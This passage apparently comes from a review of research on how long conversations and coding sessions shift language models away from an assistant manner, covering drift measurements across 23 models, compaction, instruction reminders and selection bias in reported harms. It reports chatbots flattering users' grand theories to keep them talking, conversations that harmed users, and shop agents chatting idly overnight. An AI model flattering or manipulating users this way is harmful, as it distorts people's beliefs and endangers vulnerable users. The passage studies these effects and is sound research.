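However, periodic grounding did no better than the single instruction, and their scores differed by only 0.03 points. If the instruction's influence fades as a conversation gets longer, repeating it should have worked better, though 12 turns may be too few to show this. The judges gave each conversation one overall score, so the pilot can't show whether the untreated conversations got worse over time or were bad from the start. The masking was also imperfect, because a simple classifier could guess the condition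 from the assistant's wording in 15 of the 27 conversations, compared with nine expected by chance. Since every user was simulated, Liu and colleagues don't claim that the method would help patients.

### Real coding sessions with test questions added

Ding and colleagues collected long programming sessions from real work, but took their measurements by adding personal questions to copies of each session. They compared the answers with those given after equally long filler, so length can't explain any difference. The comparison doesn't show that the particular history matters, because shuffled sessions and sessions about unrelated work shifted Claude Sonnet 5's answers about as much as the correct sessions did.

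In the broadest comparison, 23 models from ten organisations were given the same Claude Code session. On questions about coding and the model itself, 17 of them answered less like an assistant after the session than after filler, by at least 0.3 points on the scale from 0 to 3. Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted the size of the shift. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by 0.83 points, while Claude Opus 4.1's didn't fall.

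Opus 4.1 scored only 0.88 even after filler. It was already answering as if it had preferences, so its score had little room to fall, which may make it look like the stable model. A small gap means that real work didn't change the model's manner much, but that manner may still be far from the assistant manner described in the rubric.

Among six models that drifted, answers about the relationship with the user shifted by 0.63 points on average and answers about personal preferences by 0.42, compared with only 0.09 for answers to questions such as "Who are you?" The models still identified themselves correctly, but they had become readier to talk about their tastes and feelings.

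There were also practical effects, which depended on the task. When the researchers asked for a single command with no introduction, Claude Sonnet 4.6's reply at one late point was about 14 times as long after the real history as after filler. There was no such effect when they asked for one exact word or an exact line of data. When three models had to continue the programming work, the real history improved their next tool call, mostly where it concerned the same task and so contained relevant file names and error messages. A developer who judged the agent by its next edit would probably not have noticed any drift.

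Compacting the conversation into a summary didn't reliably reset the models' manner. Across 169 compactions in the full collection, the average gap changed by only −0.03 points, probably because very little material is enough to produce the shift. Sonnet 4.5 showed it at the first step of the session, Haiku 4.5 by the fifth and Sonnet 4.6 by the 25th. In the session used for the 23 models, the researchers took their next measurement 100 steps after each compaction, so they would have missed a brief reset. By then, new work could easily have restored whatever the summary had removed.

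"Drift" is also a slightly misleading word for this change, which was complete within 25 of 9,643 steps. A change that early is more like a response to the type of material than gradual deterioration over a long session.

Restating instructions worked, but it depended on which instructions. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 5 in ten sessions.

| Text inserted into the session | Average score (0–3) |
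|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Unrelated exchanges with the same structure | 1.90–2.16 |
| Reminder of being an AI assistant, with one example of a required format | 2.91 |
| The same instructions stated twice, without the example | 2.99 |

Unrelated exchanges produced part of the effect, so some of it comes from any orderly interruption. The rest is less impressive than it looks from the scores, because the reminder more or less gave the model the answer to the test question. The reminder included a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and the question was what kind of code it finds most beautiful.

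A reminder of its task is a better comparison for a working agent. The researchers also restated the session's original goal word for word and told the model to keep working towards it. The effect of this reminder faded towards the level of no reminder over the next hundred messages, while the effect of the reminder about being an assistant held. A goal specifies what an agent should produce, but apparently does little to keep how it talks stable. A purchasing agent would likewise need separate reminders of the price limit and of which party it represents.

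The main weakness is that most of the 23 models were continuing a transcript Claude had written, and Ding and colleagues haven't tested how far all of them drift in their own sessions. The models may simply have imitated Claude's more personal style. Claude Code sessions shifted the same model about twice as much as sessions from OpenAI's Codex, which fits imitation, although the sessions may differ in other ways. Cohere's small Command R7B moved the other way, becoming slightly more assistant-like. The study is good evidence that a working transcript can change how a model talks, but not that each of these models would change as much while doing its own work.

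### The conversations nobody reports

Brooks's transcripts became public because something went badly wrong, and the shop's night-time chats because they were funny. Neither record includes the number of similar conversations in which nothing happened, so neither can show how often conversations go badly. Suppose people have ten million long personal chats in a month. If one in 100,000 goes badly, there are 100 cases, and if one in 100 does, there are 100,000. Even 100 cases would give several newspapers enough to report, so the coverage might be much the same at either rate.

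Larger collections can also be unrepresentative. A Stanford study led by Jared Moore used logs from 19 harmed users, which Futurism reports contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 82 messages per conversation. The logs provide plenty of data on how harmful conversations develop, but they can't be used to estimate the risk for an ordinary user, because the researchers recruited people who had already reported harm.

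Selection alone can make it look as if long chats cause bad replies. Suppose a thousand people each bring a chatbot a grand theory. In 900 chats the model is sceptical and the user leaves after ten messages. In the other 100 it is enthusiastic from its first reply, and the user stays for 500. All the bad replies are then in the long chats because flattery kept those users talking, although the model's behaviour did not change during any chat. Real cases probably involve both selection and drift, and only experiments that fix the length, or test the same conversation at several points, can separate them.

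A few published sources do report rates. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) finds a severe potential for distorting users' beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with much higher rates in personal areas such as relationships. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both rates are fairly low, but neither measures drift. The first doesn't compare early replies with late ones, and the second describes users, most of whom may have received good answers.

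Rare events are also hard to count automatically. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other messages would produce about ten false alarms for every real case. The Stanford group that collected the harmed users' logs therefore recommends checking such estimates by hand and asks companies to share borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

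The coding sessions are less affected by this selection, since their donors didn't need to have noticed anything strange. But the 29 donors came largely from one professional network, and all chose to take part. Anthropic reports only that the shop's agents "sometimes" chatted overnight. Someone with the Slack logs could fairly easily count the nights on which the agents talked and the messages they exchanged before the tone changed, and note whether a customer or an unfinished order had interrupted them. The same data for working hours would show whether the shop's tasks lowered the risk of drift per message or merely left less time for idle talk.
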